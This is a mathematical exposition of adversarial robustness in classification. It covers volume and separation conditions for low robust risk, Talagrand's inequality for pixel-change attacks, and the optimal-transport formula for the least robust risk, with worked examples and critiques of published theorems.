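The bound is useful for class $k$ only when $\delta<p_k$. With 100 balanced classes, each $p_k$ is 0.01, so a robust risk of $\delta=0.02$ is too high for the theorem to give information about any particular class. The classifier could be perfect on 98 classes and always wrong on the other two.

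The classifier still has to do well on most classes. Classes with an error of at least $t$ can have a combined share of at most $\delta/t$. In the same example, at most four classes have an error of 1/2 or more, so at least 96 keep more than half of their mass in their small safe regions.

*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition for balanced classes with error $\delta$ instead of $K\delta$. The proof doesn't support this change, which makes the sharper form of the theorem, with the constant $\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)$, false. For example, suppose there are three balanced classes and the classifier divides the ball into three equal sectors, one for each label. Classes 2 and 3 lie in tiny sets deep inside their own sectors, as does 97% of class 1. The other 3% of class 1 is spread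 uniformly over the ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$. The robust risk is at most 0.01. Any set that holds 99% of class 1 must contain at least two thirds of the ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$, but the restated condition would require one that fills at most a third of it.

The number of classes has little effect on the exponent. If the region $A_k$ fills $1/K$ of the ball, the bound on the volume of $S$ falls by a further factor of $K$, which adds only $\ln K$ to the exponent. For $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent rises from 82.6 to 84.9 with ten classes and to 89.5 with a thousand.

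### How much the theorem adds

The volume is this small mostly because of the assumption about the boundary. It places every class within a ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$, which has volume $v_n(1-\varepsilon)^n$. In the example, all the data therefore occupy at most $e^{-83}$ of the input space, whether or not a robust classifier exists.

To find what the theorem adds, we can divide its bound by the volume of this inner ball:

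$$\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(S)}{v_n(1-\varepsilon)^n}\le\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)}{v_n}.$$

If a label covers a tenth of the input space, $1-\delta$ of its class's mass lies in at most a tenth of the inner ball. This restricts the class, but the restriction does not become stronger as the dimension grows.

For a constant classifier, the right-hand side is 1, so the theorem places no restriction on the distribution. Pal and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution of 95% dogs and 5% cats, where always answering "dog" is robust however widely the dogs are spread within the allowed ball. The cats are also unrestricted, because $\delta/p_k=1$ for them. The paper attributes the weak conclusion to the problem itself, since some barely localized distributions still have very robust classifiers.

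Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say the theorem requires the volume of the class supports to shrink exponentially with the dimension, and they consider its requirements much stronger than researchers usually expect of natural images. However, any data that keep the assumed distance from the boundary meet the exponential requirement automatically. The theorem also concerns a set that holds $1-\delta$ of a class, and this set can be much smaller than the support.

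Step 5 of the proof gives up a little precision. Without it, a region that fills $1/K$ of the ball has a safe part that fills at most

$$\left(\frac{K^{-1/n}-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^n\approx K^{-1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

of the inner ball. For ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about 7.7% instead of 10%. No better bound is possible for a single region, because the region could itself be a ball with the same centre, in which case the bound is exact.

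A stronger bound comes from comparing two regions. Let $S$ be the safe points of class $k$ within the inner ball and $T$ the safe points of all the other classes there. Points $x$ in $S$ and $y$ in $T$ are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and both have length at most $1-\varepsilon$. Their midpoint therefore satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{x+y}{2}\right\|^2=\frac{\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2}{2}-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{4}\le(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2.$$

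By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the set of all such midpoints has at least the volume of the smaller of $S$ and $T$. That smaller set therefore fills at most a fraction

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

of the inner ball. For $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is 0.77%, so at most one class can have a safe region larger than that. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the fraction is about $5\times10^{-9}$. Unlike the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, this reduction comes from robustness and not from the assumption about the boundary.

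A simple classifier comes fairly close to the bound. If it splits the 784-dimensional ball in half with a flat cut through the centre, the safe part of each half fills about 0.09% of the inner ball.

### Why the data must stay away from the boundary

An input close to the edge of the input space can be safe because the adversary has no room to move it outwards. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around such a point is not contained in $A_k$, so step 3 of the proof fails. The safe region can then be much larger than the theorem allows.

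Suppose class 1 is uniform on the ball of radius 0.5, class 2 is uniform on the shell between radius 0.7 and radius 1, and both classes are equally common. A classifier that compares an input's length with 0.6 has zero robust risk at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but in 784 dimensions class 2 fills all but about $e^{-280}$ of the unit ball's volume. Class 1 is still localized in this example, but the claim about one class can also fail. If the dogs in the earlier example are uniform on the whole ball, any set that holds 95% of them has at least 95% of the ball's volume. If the cats are also uniform on the ball, no set of cats can satisfy the condition either.

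(The appendix of the 2023 paper prints the assumption as "the supports lie within radius $c$", with $c=0.1$ as an example. Its proof instead uses a gap of 0.1 between the supports and the boundary.)

Real data may violate the assumption. Pal and colleagues scale every image to length 1 in their MNIST experiments, which places it on the boundary of the unit ball. A larger input space restores the gap between the data and the boundary, but the exponential factor then depends on the size chosen. With $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a ball of radius 1.1 is just large enough and gives a factor of $e^{-75}$. A ball of radius 2 gives $e^{-40}$, even though the data lie in the unit ball, which fills only $2^{-784}$, or about $e^{-543}$, of that space.

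For images in the cube $[0,1]^{784}$ with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the theorem becomes weaker still. The ball of perturbations is tiny compared with the cube, and the Brunn–Minkowski step gives a factor of only

$$\left(1-\varepsilon v_n^{1/n}\right)^n\approx e^{-11.6}.$$

The theorem assumes that the data stay at least 0.1 away from the cube's boundary, so every pixel value lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This alone confines the data to a volume of $0.8^{784}$, or about $e^{-175}$. The theorem improves on this bound only if $A_k$ already has a volume below about $e^{-163}$.

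### Volume as a test for Gaussian classes

The necessary condition would be useful in practice if its failure showed that no robust classifier exists. Emmanouilidis and colleagues propose such a test for Gaussian classes, whose localization is easy to calculate. If class $k$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, consider the ellipsoid

$$S=\{x:(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\le r^2\}.$$

The ellipsoid $S$ has mass $F_n(r^2)$, where $F_n$ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, and volume $v_nr^n\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$. The class is localized on $S$ if $F_n(r^2)\ge1-\delta$ and the volume is at most $Ce^{-\lambda}$. (The published theorem has the inequality for $\delta$ reversed.) No other set with the same mass has a smaller volume, because the density is higher everywhere inside the ellipsoid than outside it.

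The problem with the proposed test is that it does not specify the constant $C$. The original theorem sets $C$ to the volume of a decision region in a bounded input space. Gaussian classes extend over all of space, so at least one decision region has infinite volume and the theorem may give no bound.

Suppose two Gaussian classes in 784 dimensions each have identity covariance, and their means are 20 apart. A flat boundary halfway between the means has a robust risk of about $3\times10^{-7}$ at $\varepsilon=5$. The smallest set that holds 99% of either class is a ball of radius 29.6, whose volume is $29.6^{784}$ times that of the unit ball. A test with $C$ equal to the volume of the unit ball would therefore wrongly rule out a robust classifier. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists either, because localized classes can still overlap.

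### When the adversary changes a few pixels

With an $\ell_0$ budget, changing one pixel is enough to move any image to the boundary of the cube, so the assumption about the boundary is useless here. In 2024 Pal and colleagues replaced the Brunn–Minkowski inequality with a result about Hamming distance that does not need this assumption.

That result comes from Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*. Let $D$ be a subset of the cube with positive volume, and let $h(x)$ be the number of coordinates of $x$ that one must change to reach $D$. For a uniformly random $x$,

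$$\Pr(h(x)\ge t)\le\frac{e^{-t^2/n}}{\mathrm{Vol}(D)}.$$

Talagrand proves this by bounding the average of $e^{sh(x)}$ for $s>0$. He shows by induction on the number of coordinates that this average is at most $a(s)^n/\mathrm{Vol}(D)$, where $a(s)=\frac12+\frac{e^s+e^{-s}}4$.

Suppose the claim holds for $n-1$ coordinates. Fix the last coordinate of $x$ at $\omega$, let $D_\omega$ be the slice of $D$ at that value, and let $D'$ be the projection of $D$ onto the other coordinates. One way to reach $D$ is to keep $\omega$ and move the other coordinates into $D_\omega$. Another is to move them into $D'$ and then change the last coordinate, at a cost of one extra change. The average over the other coordinates is therefore at most

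$$a(s)^{n-1}\min\left(\frac{e^s}{\mathrm{Vol}(D')},\frac1{\mathrm{Vol}(D_\omega)}\right).$$

Let $g(\omega)=\mathrm{Vol}(D_\omega)/\mathrm{Vol}(D')$, which lies between 0 and 1. An inequality in one variable completes the induction:

$$\int\min\left(e^s,\frac1g\right)d\omega\int g\,d\omega\le a(s).$$

Since $a(s)\le e^{s^2/4}$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that $h(x)\ge t$ by $e^{-st+s^2n/4}/\mathrm{Vol}(D)$. Choosing $s=2t/n$ gives the result.

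To obtain the necessary condition, Pal and colleagues again choose a class $k$ with robust error at most $\delta$. They take $D$ to be the complement of $A_k$. Every safe point of class $k$ is more than $\varepsilon$ changes away from $D$, so the safe region $S=A_k^{-\varepsilon}$ satisfies

$$q_k(S)\ge1-\delta,\qquad\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C e^{-\varepsilon^2/n},\qquad C=\frac1{1-\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)}.$$

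With balanced classes, the same holds for every class, with error $K\delta$. A constant classifier again gives no information, since $D$ is empty and $C$ is infinite.

If $A_k$ fills at most half of the cube, then $C\le2$. Multiplying the volume bound by the maximum density $U_k$ gives exactly the lower bound of Shafahi and colleagues for $\ell_0$ attacks, so the necessary condition and the impossibility theorem both follow from the same inequality.

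For few changed pixels the condition is very weak. These are the bounds on the volume of $S$ for $n=784$:

| Changed pixels | $e^{-\varepsilon^2/n}$ | Bound if $A_k$ fills half the cube | Bound if $A_k$ fills a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 1.02 |
| 28 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 65 | 0.0046 | 0.0091 | 0.0051 |

The cube has volume 1, so both bounds for 8 pixels are useless. The bounds for 28 pixels are also useless, because $S$ lies inside $A_k$, whose volume is only 0.5 or 0.1. The theorem improves on this simple bound only when the adversary can change at least 33 pixels if $A_k$ fills half the cube, or 44 if it fills a tenth. To match the factor of $e^{-83}$ from the Euclidean example, the adversary would have to change 255 of the 784 pixels.

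Some of this weakness comes from the inequality. Talagrand also proves a sharper version, valid for $t\ge\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(1/\mathrm{Vol}(D))}$:

$$\Pr(h(x)\ge t)\le\exp\left(-\frac2n\left(t-\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac1{\mathrm{Vol}(D)}}\right)^2\right).$$

For 65 changes and a region that fills half the cube, it lowers the bound from 0.0091 to 0.0025. For 28 changes, it lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.71.

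No inequality could make the condition strong for changes to 8 pixels. For example, say that a pixel is bright if its value is above 0.5, and that one of two equally common classes is uniform on the images with at least 401 bright pixels and the other on those with at most 383. A classifier that checks whether more than 392 pixels are bright has zero robust risk against 8 changes, yet each class fills about 27% of the cube. With 28 changes, the safe region of the "more than 392" label shrinks to about 2% of the cube, so the theorem's bound of roughly 0.7 is far from tight for this classifier.

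The condition also weakens as images grow, unless the number of changed pixels grows at least as fast as $\sqrt n$. Pal and colleagues argue that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, must be localized because people still recognize its images after a few pixels change, but the paper notes that the localization parameters are unknown. For a 224 by 224 greyscale image with ten changed pixels, $e^{-\varepsilon^2/n}$ is 0.998. Since $C$ is at least 1, human robustness to ten changed pixels implies almost nothing about the volume of a class of such images.

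## Separated class regions as the condition for low robust risk

Localized classes can all share one small set. For example, if ten equally common classes are uniform on the same cube of side 0.1 inside $[0,1]^{784}$, each has all its mass in a volume of $10^{-784}$, but no classifier has a risk below 0.9, even without an adversary. In 2023, Pal and colleagues therefore defined a stronger condition that also limits how close the classes can be.

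### Strong localization

A distribution is $(\varepsilon,\delta,\gamma)$-strongly localized if there are sets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ such that, for every class $k$,

$$q_k(S_k)\ge1-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad q_k\Bigl(\bigcup_{j\ne k}S_j^{+2\varepsilon}\Bigr)\le\gamma.$$

In words, each class has nearly all its mass in its own set and little mass within $2\varepsilon$ of the other sets.

Theorem: if the distribution is $(\varepsilon,\delta,\gamma)$-strongly localized, some hard classifier has robust risk at most $\delta+\gamma$.

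The proof builds the classifier region by region.

1. Let $C_k$ be the expansion $S_k^{+\varepsilon}$ without the points that also lie in the expansion $S_j^{+\varepsilon}$ of another class's set. No point belongs to two of the $C_k$. The classifier answers $k$ on $C_k$ and 1 everywhere else.
2. Take a point $x$ of class $k$ that lies in $S_k$ and is more than $2\varepsilon$ from every other $S_j$. If the adversary moves it to $x'$, at most $\varepsilon$ away, then $x'$ lies in $S_k^{+\varepsilon}$.
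3. The point $x'$ cannot lie in $S_j^{+\varepsilon}$ for any other $j$. Otherwise, by the triangle inequality, $x$ would be within $2\varepsilon$ of $S_j$. So $x'$ lies in $C_k$ and gets the label $k$, and $x$ is safe.
4. The remaining points of class $k$ are either outside $S_k$, with mass at most $\delta$, or within $2\varepsilon$ of another set, with mass at most $\gamma$. Every class therefore has an error of at most $\delta+\gamma$, and so does their weighted average.

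The proof uses the separation between classes, not their volume. It relies on no property of the distance except the triangle inequality, and in 2024 Pal and colleagues extended the theorem from Euclidean distance to any distance. For example, if one class is uniform on $[0,0.1]^{784}$ and the other on $[0.9,1]^{784}$, an image from one class differs from every image of the other in all 784 pixels. A classifier that checks whether most pixels are below 0.5 therefore has zero robust risk against 391 changed pixels. The bright and dark image classes described earlier were also separated in this sense, although each filled about 27% of the cube.

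The theorem guarantees that a classifier exists but gives no practical way to find one. The sets for "cat" and "dog" may be so complicated that no efficient algorithm can learn them, as Pal and colleagues acknowledge.

### The converse

Under Euclidean distance, separation is necessary because, by the earlier midpoint argument, the contractions $S_k=A_k^{-\varepsilon}$ of any hard classifier's decision regions are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Pal and colleagues do not prove this necessity.

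It follows that $S_k$ contains no point within $2\varepsilon$ of another $S_j$. Any mass that class $k$ has within $2\varepsilon$ of another $S_j$ therefore lies outside $S_k$ and counts toward the classifier's error on that class. If the classifier's error is at most $\eta$ on every class, the distribution is $(\varepsilon,\eta,\eta)$-strongly localized. With balanced classes and robust risk $\delta$, we can take $\eta=K\delta$.

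The theorem then gives back an upper bound of $2\eta$ instead of $\eta$. This happens because it counts mass twice if that mass is both outside $S_k$ and close to another set. Removing the double counting gives an exact formula for the least robust risk among hard classifiers:

$$R^*_{\text{hard}}=1-\sup\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,q_k(S_k),$$

where the supremum is over all sets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ that are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

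- For any such sets, the expansions $S_k^{+\varepsilon}$ are disjoint. A classifier that answers $k$ on $S_k^{+\varepsilon}$ is safe on all of $S_k$, so its robust risk is at most $1-\sum_k p_kq_k(S_k)$.
- For any hard classifier, the contractions of its regions are such sets, and its robust risk is exactly $1-\sum_k p_kq_k(S_k)$.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) had already described the optimum this way for any number of classes in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. They call the maximizer the $r$-Optimal classifier, where $r$ is the budget. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) cites several proofs that some classifier attains the optimum when there are two classes. With three or more classes, $R^*_{\text{hard}}$ can be higher than $R^*$, as in the earlier three-point example.

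In the earlier example, class 1 is uniform on $[0,1]$, class 2 is uniform on $[2,4]$, and the budget is 1. Every point in $[0,1)$ is more than 2 away from every point in $[3,4]$. These two sets contain all of the probability of class 1 and half that of class 2, which again gives a minimum robust risk of 0.25.

With more classes, the best choice can leave one of the sets empty. Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 are single points on a line at 0, $1.5\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$. Class 2 is too close to both others, but classes 1 and 3 are far enough apart. A hard classifier can robustly classify either classes 1 and 3 or only class 2, so $R^*_{\text{hard}}$ is the smaller of $p_2$ and $p_1+p_3$.

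*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) finds the same choice in a problem with labels −1, 0 and 1. Among classifiers that divide a line into intervals, the optimal one either ignores class 0, if that class is rare, or keeps the regions for −1 and 1 at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. A middle region narrower than $2\varepsilon$ is not useful because none of its points are at least $\varepsilon$ from both boundaries, so it shrinks the neighbouring regions without protecting any of class 0.

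For a finite dataset with equally weighted points, the formula becomes the problem of removing as few points as possible so that all remaining points with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The fraction removed is $R^*_{\text{hard}}$ for that dataset. Yang and colleagues use this deletion to clean training data. They draw a graph with an edge between any two differently labelled points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, and look for the smallest set of points that includes an endpoint of every edge.

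With two labels, every edge joins the two classes, and a fast matching algorithm finds the minimum. The formula is the same with three or more labels, but evaluating it is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, although a greedy algorithm never removes more than twice the minimum.

### Why the distance is 2ε

In 2023, Pal and colleagues suspected that a better construction would need an expansion of only $\varepsilon$ in the definition of strong localization. The converse rules this out. For example, two equally common classes could each lie on a single point, with the points $1.5\varepsilon$ apart. Neither point is within $\varepsilon$ of the other, so the weaker condition holds with $\delta=\gamma=0$. But the adversary can move both points to their midpoint, so every classifier has robust risk of at least 1/2.

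A robust classifier requires that no image be both a slightly altered dog and a slightly altered cat. Their informal argument was only that a slightly altered dog doesn't look like a cat, which is a weaker condition. Their 2024 paper makes the same mistake in a three-pixel example. It assumes that changing one pixel never turns an image of one class into an image of the other, and concludes that a classifier can withstand one change. But if a cat and a dog differ in exactly two pixels, changing one pixel in each can produce the same image.

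The converse requires that the adversary can reach a common point from both inputs. In a convex input space with any norm, the midpoint is such a point. For the $\ell_0$ distance, the adversary can copy half of the differing pixels from one image to the other.

If the input space has gaps, differently labelled points closer than $2\varepsilon$ can both be safe. For example, two images with 256 grey levels might differ by one level, or 1/255, in a single pixel. With a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon = 0.6/255$, the adversary can't change either image, although they are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. In general, the sets of allowed perturbations around two differently labelled safe points must not intersect. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) uses this requirement for perturbation regions of any shape.

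### From separation to small volume

In high-dimensional Euclidean space, the volume condition follows from separation. Suppose the sets $S_k$ are nonempty, lie in the ball of radius $1-\varepsilon$ and are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Their $\varepsilon$-expansions are disjoint and fit inside the unit ball. If $s_k$ is the fraction of the unit ball's volume that $S_k$ fills, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives

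$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(s_k^{1/n}+\varepsilon\bigr)^n\le1.$$

Each set needs an empty margin around it, and in high dimensions that margin takes up far more volume than the set. If we keep only the term for class $k$ and replace the 1 with the fraction of the ball that the region $A_k$ fills, we get the volume theorem of the previous section. The converse is false, as the example of ten classes on one small cube shows.

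The inequality also limits the number of classes, since every term is at least $\varepsilon^n$. For $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is $10^{784}$, which is too large to matter in practice.

A covering argument shows that there is room for a huge number of classes. If we keep adding points to the inner ball, each more than $2\varepsilon$ from all the others, until no more fit, then balls of radius $2\varepsilon$ around the chosen points cover the inner ball. There are therefore at least $(0.9/0.2)^{784}$ points, or about $10^{512}$. Each could be the centre of its own tiny class, and the minimum robust risk would still be zero. So a large number of classes doesn't by itself make robust classification impossible.

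### Classes on crossing slabs

Pal and colleagues illustrate strong localization with two classes whose regions cross. The input space is the cube $[-1,1]^n$ with Euclidean distance. The classes are equally common, with class 1 uniform on the slab $|x_1|\le h$ and class 2 uniform on the slab $|x_2|\le h$, where $h=e^{-\alpha}/2$.

For $\alpha=5$, $h$ is 0.0034, so each slab fills 0.34% of the cube in any dimension. These classes are barely localized, and the paper gives their localization parameter as $\alpha-n$, which is negative in more than five dimensions.

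Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the whole slabs, so $\delta=0$. Expanding the second slab by $2\varepsilon$ gives the set $|x_2|\le h+2\varepsilon$. Under class 1, the coordinate $x_2$ is uniform between −1 and 1, so the mass in this set is

$$t=h+2\varepsilon.$$

By symmetry $\gamma=t$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem gives a robust risk of at most 0.0234.

The classifier in the example does better because it predicts class 1 wherever the expanded slabs overlap, so it makes no errors on class 1. Its error on class 2 is $t$, so the robust risk is $t/2$, or 0.0117.

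The example extends to $K$ classes if class $k$ is uniform on the slab $|x_k|\le h$ and $n\ge K$. A point of class $k$ is more than $2\varepsilon$ from all the other slabs only if $K-1$ independent coordinates are all larger than $t$ in absolute value. Therefore

$$\gamma=1-(1-t)^{K-1},$$

which is 0.023 for two classes, 0.19 for ten and 0.90 for a hundred. Every pair of slabs meets in the same way as before, but with a hundred classes almost every point is close to at least one other slab.

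This is only an upper bound, so the growth could come from the construction, which does not try to resolve overlaps sensibly. A natural alternative is to answer with the nearest slab, choosing the coordinate with the smallest absolute value. Let a point of class $k$ have $|x_k|=u$, and let $v$ be the absolute value of another coordinate. The cheapest attack makes the two equal, by raising one and lowering the other by $(v-u)/2$ each, at a Euclidean cost of $(v-u)/\sqrt2$. It is within the budget when $v\le u+\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so the robust risk is

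$$1-\frac1h\int_0^h\bigl(1-u-\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{K-1}du.$$

This classifier improves on the theorem's bound, but its robust risk is still 0.79 for a hundred classes.

Another option is to put the classes in a fixed order and answer with the first $k$ for which $|x_k|\le h+\varepsilon$. Class $k$ then loses only the points near an earlier slab, and has an error of $1-(1-t)^{k-1}$. Averaging over the classes gives

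$$1-\frac{1-(1-t)^K}{Kt}.$$

This classifier has a lower robust risk than the nearest-slab classifier because only one of two conflicting classes loses points, but its errors are very uneven across classes. With a hundred classes, its error is 0% on class 1 and 90% on class 100, whereas the nearest-slab classifier has a 79% error on every class.

One adversary can be used to find how much of the growth no classifier can avoid. Whenever its budget allows, it replaces the absolute values of all coordinates with absolute value at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ by their average, keeping the signs. If there are $m$ such coordinates, the altered point has the same distribution for each of the $m$ classes it could have come from, so no classifier can be right on more than $1/m$ of these cases on average.

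With one small coordinate besides $x_k$, the change always fits the budget. With two, it fits in at least 90% of cases, and with three, in at least 74%. Adding up the resulting errors gives a lower bound for every classifier, including randomized ones.

| Classes | Bound from the theorem | Nearest slab | Fixed order | Lower bound for any classifier | Lowest risk without an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
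| 2 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Most of the growth therefore reflects a real increase in the lowest achievable robust risk, which is at least 0.40 for a hundred classes, more than 30 times its value for two. The theorem overstates the risk for a hundred classes, since 0.61 is achievable. The last column shows that overlap between the slabs without an adversary accounts for only a small part of this risk.

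The growth depends on the slabs crossing. If the slabs keep their thickness of $2h$ but are parallel, at different values of the first coordinate, 75 of them fit in the cube with gaps larger than $2\varepsilon$. The minimum robust risk for those 75 classes is zero, although each class fills as much volume as a crossing slab.

### Perfectly separated classes

When the class supports are pairwise more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, $\delta=\gamma=0$ and the region-by-region classifier has zero robust risk, but it may assign an arbitrary label to most of the input space. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the more natural rule of predicting the class whose support is nearest.

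Let $X_k$ be the support of class $k$, and suppose the supports of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Consider the classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearest support. A class $k$ point is at distance zero from $X_k$ and more than $2\varepsilon$ from every other support. Moving the point by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each of these distances by at most $\varepsilon$, so it stays within $\varepsilon$ of $X_k$ and more than $\varepsilon$ from the other supports, and the classifier still outputs $k$. The argument works for any metric and any number of classes.

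Yang and colleagues state the result in terms of the functions

$$f_k(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_k)}{\varepsilon}.$$

These functions are Lipschitz with constant $1/\varepsilon$, so a step of length $\varepsilon$ changes each by at most 1. At a data point, the value for the true class is at least 2 lower than any other, so no allowed perturbation can reverse the order. Scores that change slowly around the data can therefore give a robust classifier. This is relevant to neural networks, which usually compute a continuous score for each class and pick the best.

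The same rule works for imperfectly separated classes if we replace the supports with the sets $S_k$ from the formula for $R^*_{\text{hard}}$. The nearest-set classifier is safe on any sets that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The nearest-slab classifier did worse than the fixed order because the full slabs were not separated. If we first remove from each slab the points within $2\varepsilon$ of an earlier slab, the nearest-set rule's robust risk is no higher than the fixed order's.

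Yang and colleagues define separation as a distance of at least $2\varepsilon$. This is slightly too weak when the adversary may move a point by the full $\varepsilon$, because two points exactly $2\varepsilon$ apart can then both be moved to their midpoint. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) avoids this by requiring a distance strictly greater than $2\varepsilon$. The difference can affect the lowest possible robust risk. In a three-class example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, this risk jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 when the gap between one class and the other two shrinks to exactly $2\varepsilon$.

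When classes are separated, many classifiers usually have zero robust risk. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) gives an example with four open balls of radius $\varepsilon$ centred on the corners of a square with side $2\varepsilon$. Neighbouring balls share no point because they are open, and balls at opposite corners belong to the same class. A classifier has zero robust risk if the region it labels class 1 contains both class 1 balls and does not overlap either class 2 ball. No straight line separates these classes, so a robust classifier can exist even when no linear classifier is robust.

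Perfect separation also removes any conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy, since the nearest-support classifier has zero error with and without an adversary. When classes overlap, the two goals can require different classifiers. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe a label whose probability oscillates around 1/2 so quickly that, within the adversary's budget, every point has places where the probability is above 1/2 and places where it is below. The most accurate classifier follows these oscillations and so has robust risk 1, while a constant classifier has robust risk 1/2.

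Even when the classes are perfectly separated, a learning method may not find a robust classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider two equally common classes, one uniform on $[0,0.25)$ and the other on $(0.5,1]$, with a budget of 0.1. The gap is 0.25, so zero robust risk is possible. A histogram classifier splits the line into cells and takes a majority vote in each one. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains training data, so the method gives it a default label, here that of the second class. The adversary can therefore move every point between 0.15 and 0.25, which is 40% of the first class, into a cell with the wrong label. The robust risk stays at 0.2 however much data the method receives, although its ordinary error tends to zero.

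Nearest-neighbour classifiers do not have this problem, because they label an empty region according to the closest data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the robust risk of these classifiers tends to zero for any budget slightly below $\varepsilon$ as the number of samples from perfectly separated classes grows. The proof requires the influence of distant training points to vanish throughout the ball around a test point, not only at the test point itself, which is enough for ordinary accuracy.

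Yang and colleagues note a related limitation of their result. It uses the distance to the full support of each class, but training data contain only a sample from that support. The sample can look well separated even if the supports come closer together elsewhere, so measured distances between images do not prove that the underlying classes are separated.

The number of samples needed also depends on how much larger the gap is than $2\varepsilon$. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies two classes in $n$ dimensions for which some linear classifier has zero robust risk. When the classes are far apart relative to their diameter, a standard margin-maximizing method reaches an expected ordinary error of order $1/N$ from $N$ samples. But every learning method has an expected robust risk of at least order $n/N$ on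 some pair of classes in this setting. If the gap is only just wide enough, the method must locate the boundary precisely, which requires samples close to the edge of each class.

This dependence on the dimension disappears if some linear classifier has zero robust risk even at a larger budget $\varepsilon+g$. For this case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected robust risk at budget $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\Delta^2/(g^2N)$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the input space.

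## The least robust risk for two classes

As shown earlier, no hard classifier can be robustly correct on both of two points that belong to different classes and lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Pairing mass from the two classes in this way therefore gives a lower bound on the robust risk, and the bound rises as more mass is paired. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that for two classes the highest such bound equals $R^*$. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

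### The formula

A coupling of $q_1$ and $q_2$ is a joint distribution of two points $(X_1,X_2)$ in which $X_1$ has distribution $q_1$ and $X_2$ has distribution $q_2$. It amounts to a plan for pairing all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other. Charge 1 for each unit of mass paired at a distance greater than $2\varepsilon$, and nothing for the rest. The optimal transport cost $D$ is the lowest total charge:

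$$D=\inf_{\text{couplings}}\Pr\bigl(d(X_1,X_2)>2\varepsilon\bigr).$$

If the two classes are equally common, then

$$R^*=\tfrac12(1-D).$$

When $D=1$, almost no mass can be paired within $2\varepsilon$ and $R^*$ is zero. When $D=0$, no classifier has lower robust risk than a constant one. At $\varepsilon=0$, $D$ is the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula becomes the standard one for the lowest error without an adversary.

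In the earlier example, the classes are uniform on $[0,1]$ and $[2,4]$ and the budget is 1. Only the half of class 2 between 2 and 3 lies within distance 2 of class 1, and all of that half can be paired. So $D=1/2$ and $R^*=1/4$, as before.

The factor ½ is the share of each class, and it causes confusion because papers normalize differently. It disappears if we measure mass in probabilities of the data, giving class $k$ a total mass of $p_k$. Let $M$ be the most class 1 mass that can be paired with an equal amount of class 2 mass within $2\varepsilon$. Then

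$$R^*=M,$$

which equals $\frac12(1-D)$ for equal shares. This version also holds for unequal shares, a case that Pydi and Jog added in their 2022 paper.

### Why no classifier does better

The proof of the lower bound covers randomized classifiers too. For a classifier $f$, let $e_k(x)$ be the highest error probability that the adversary can cause at a point $x$ of class $k$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other and $z$ is their midpoint, then

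$$e_1(x_1)+e_2(x_2)\ \ge\ \bigl(1-f_1(z)\bigr)+\bigl(1-f_2(z)\bigr)=1.$$

Now take any coupling. With equal shares, the robust risk is the average of the two classes' errors, so

$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[e_1(X_1)+e_2(X_2)\bigr]\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Pr\bigl(d(X_1,X_2)\le2\varepsilon\bigr).$$

The coupling with the lowest cost makes the right-hand side $\frac12(1-D)$.

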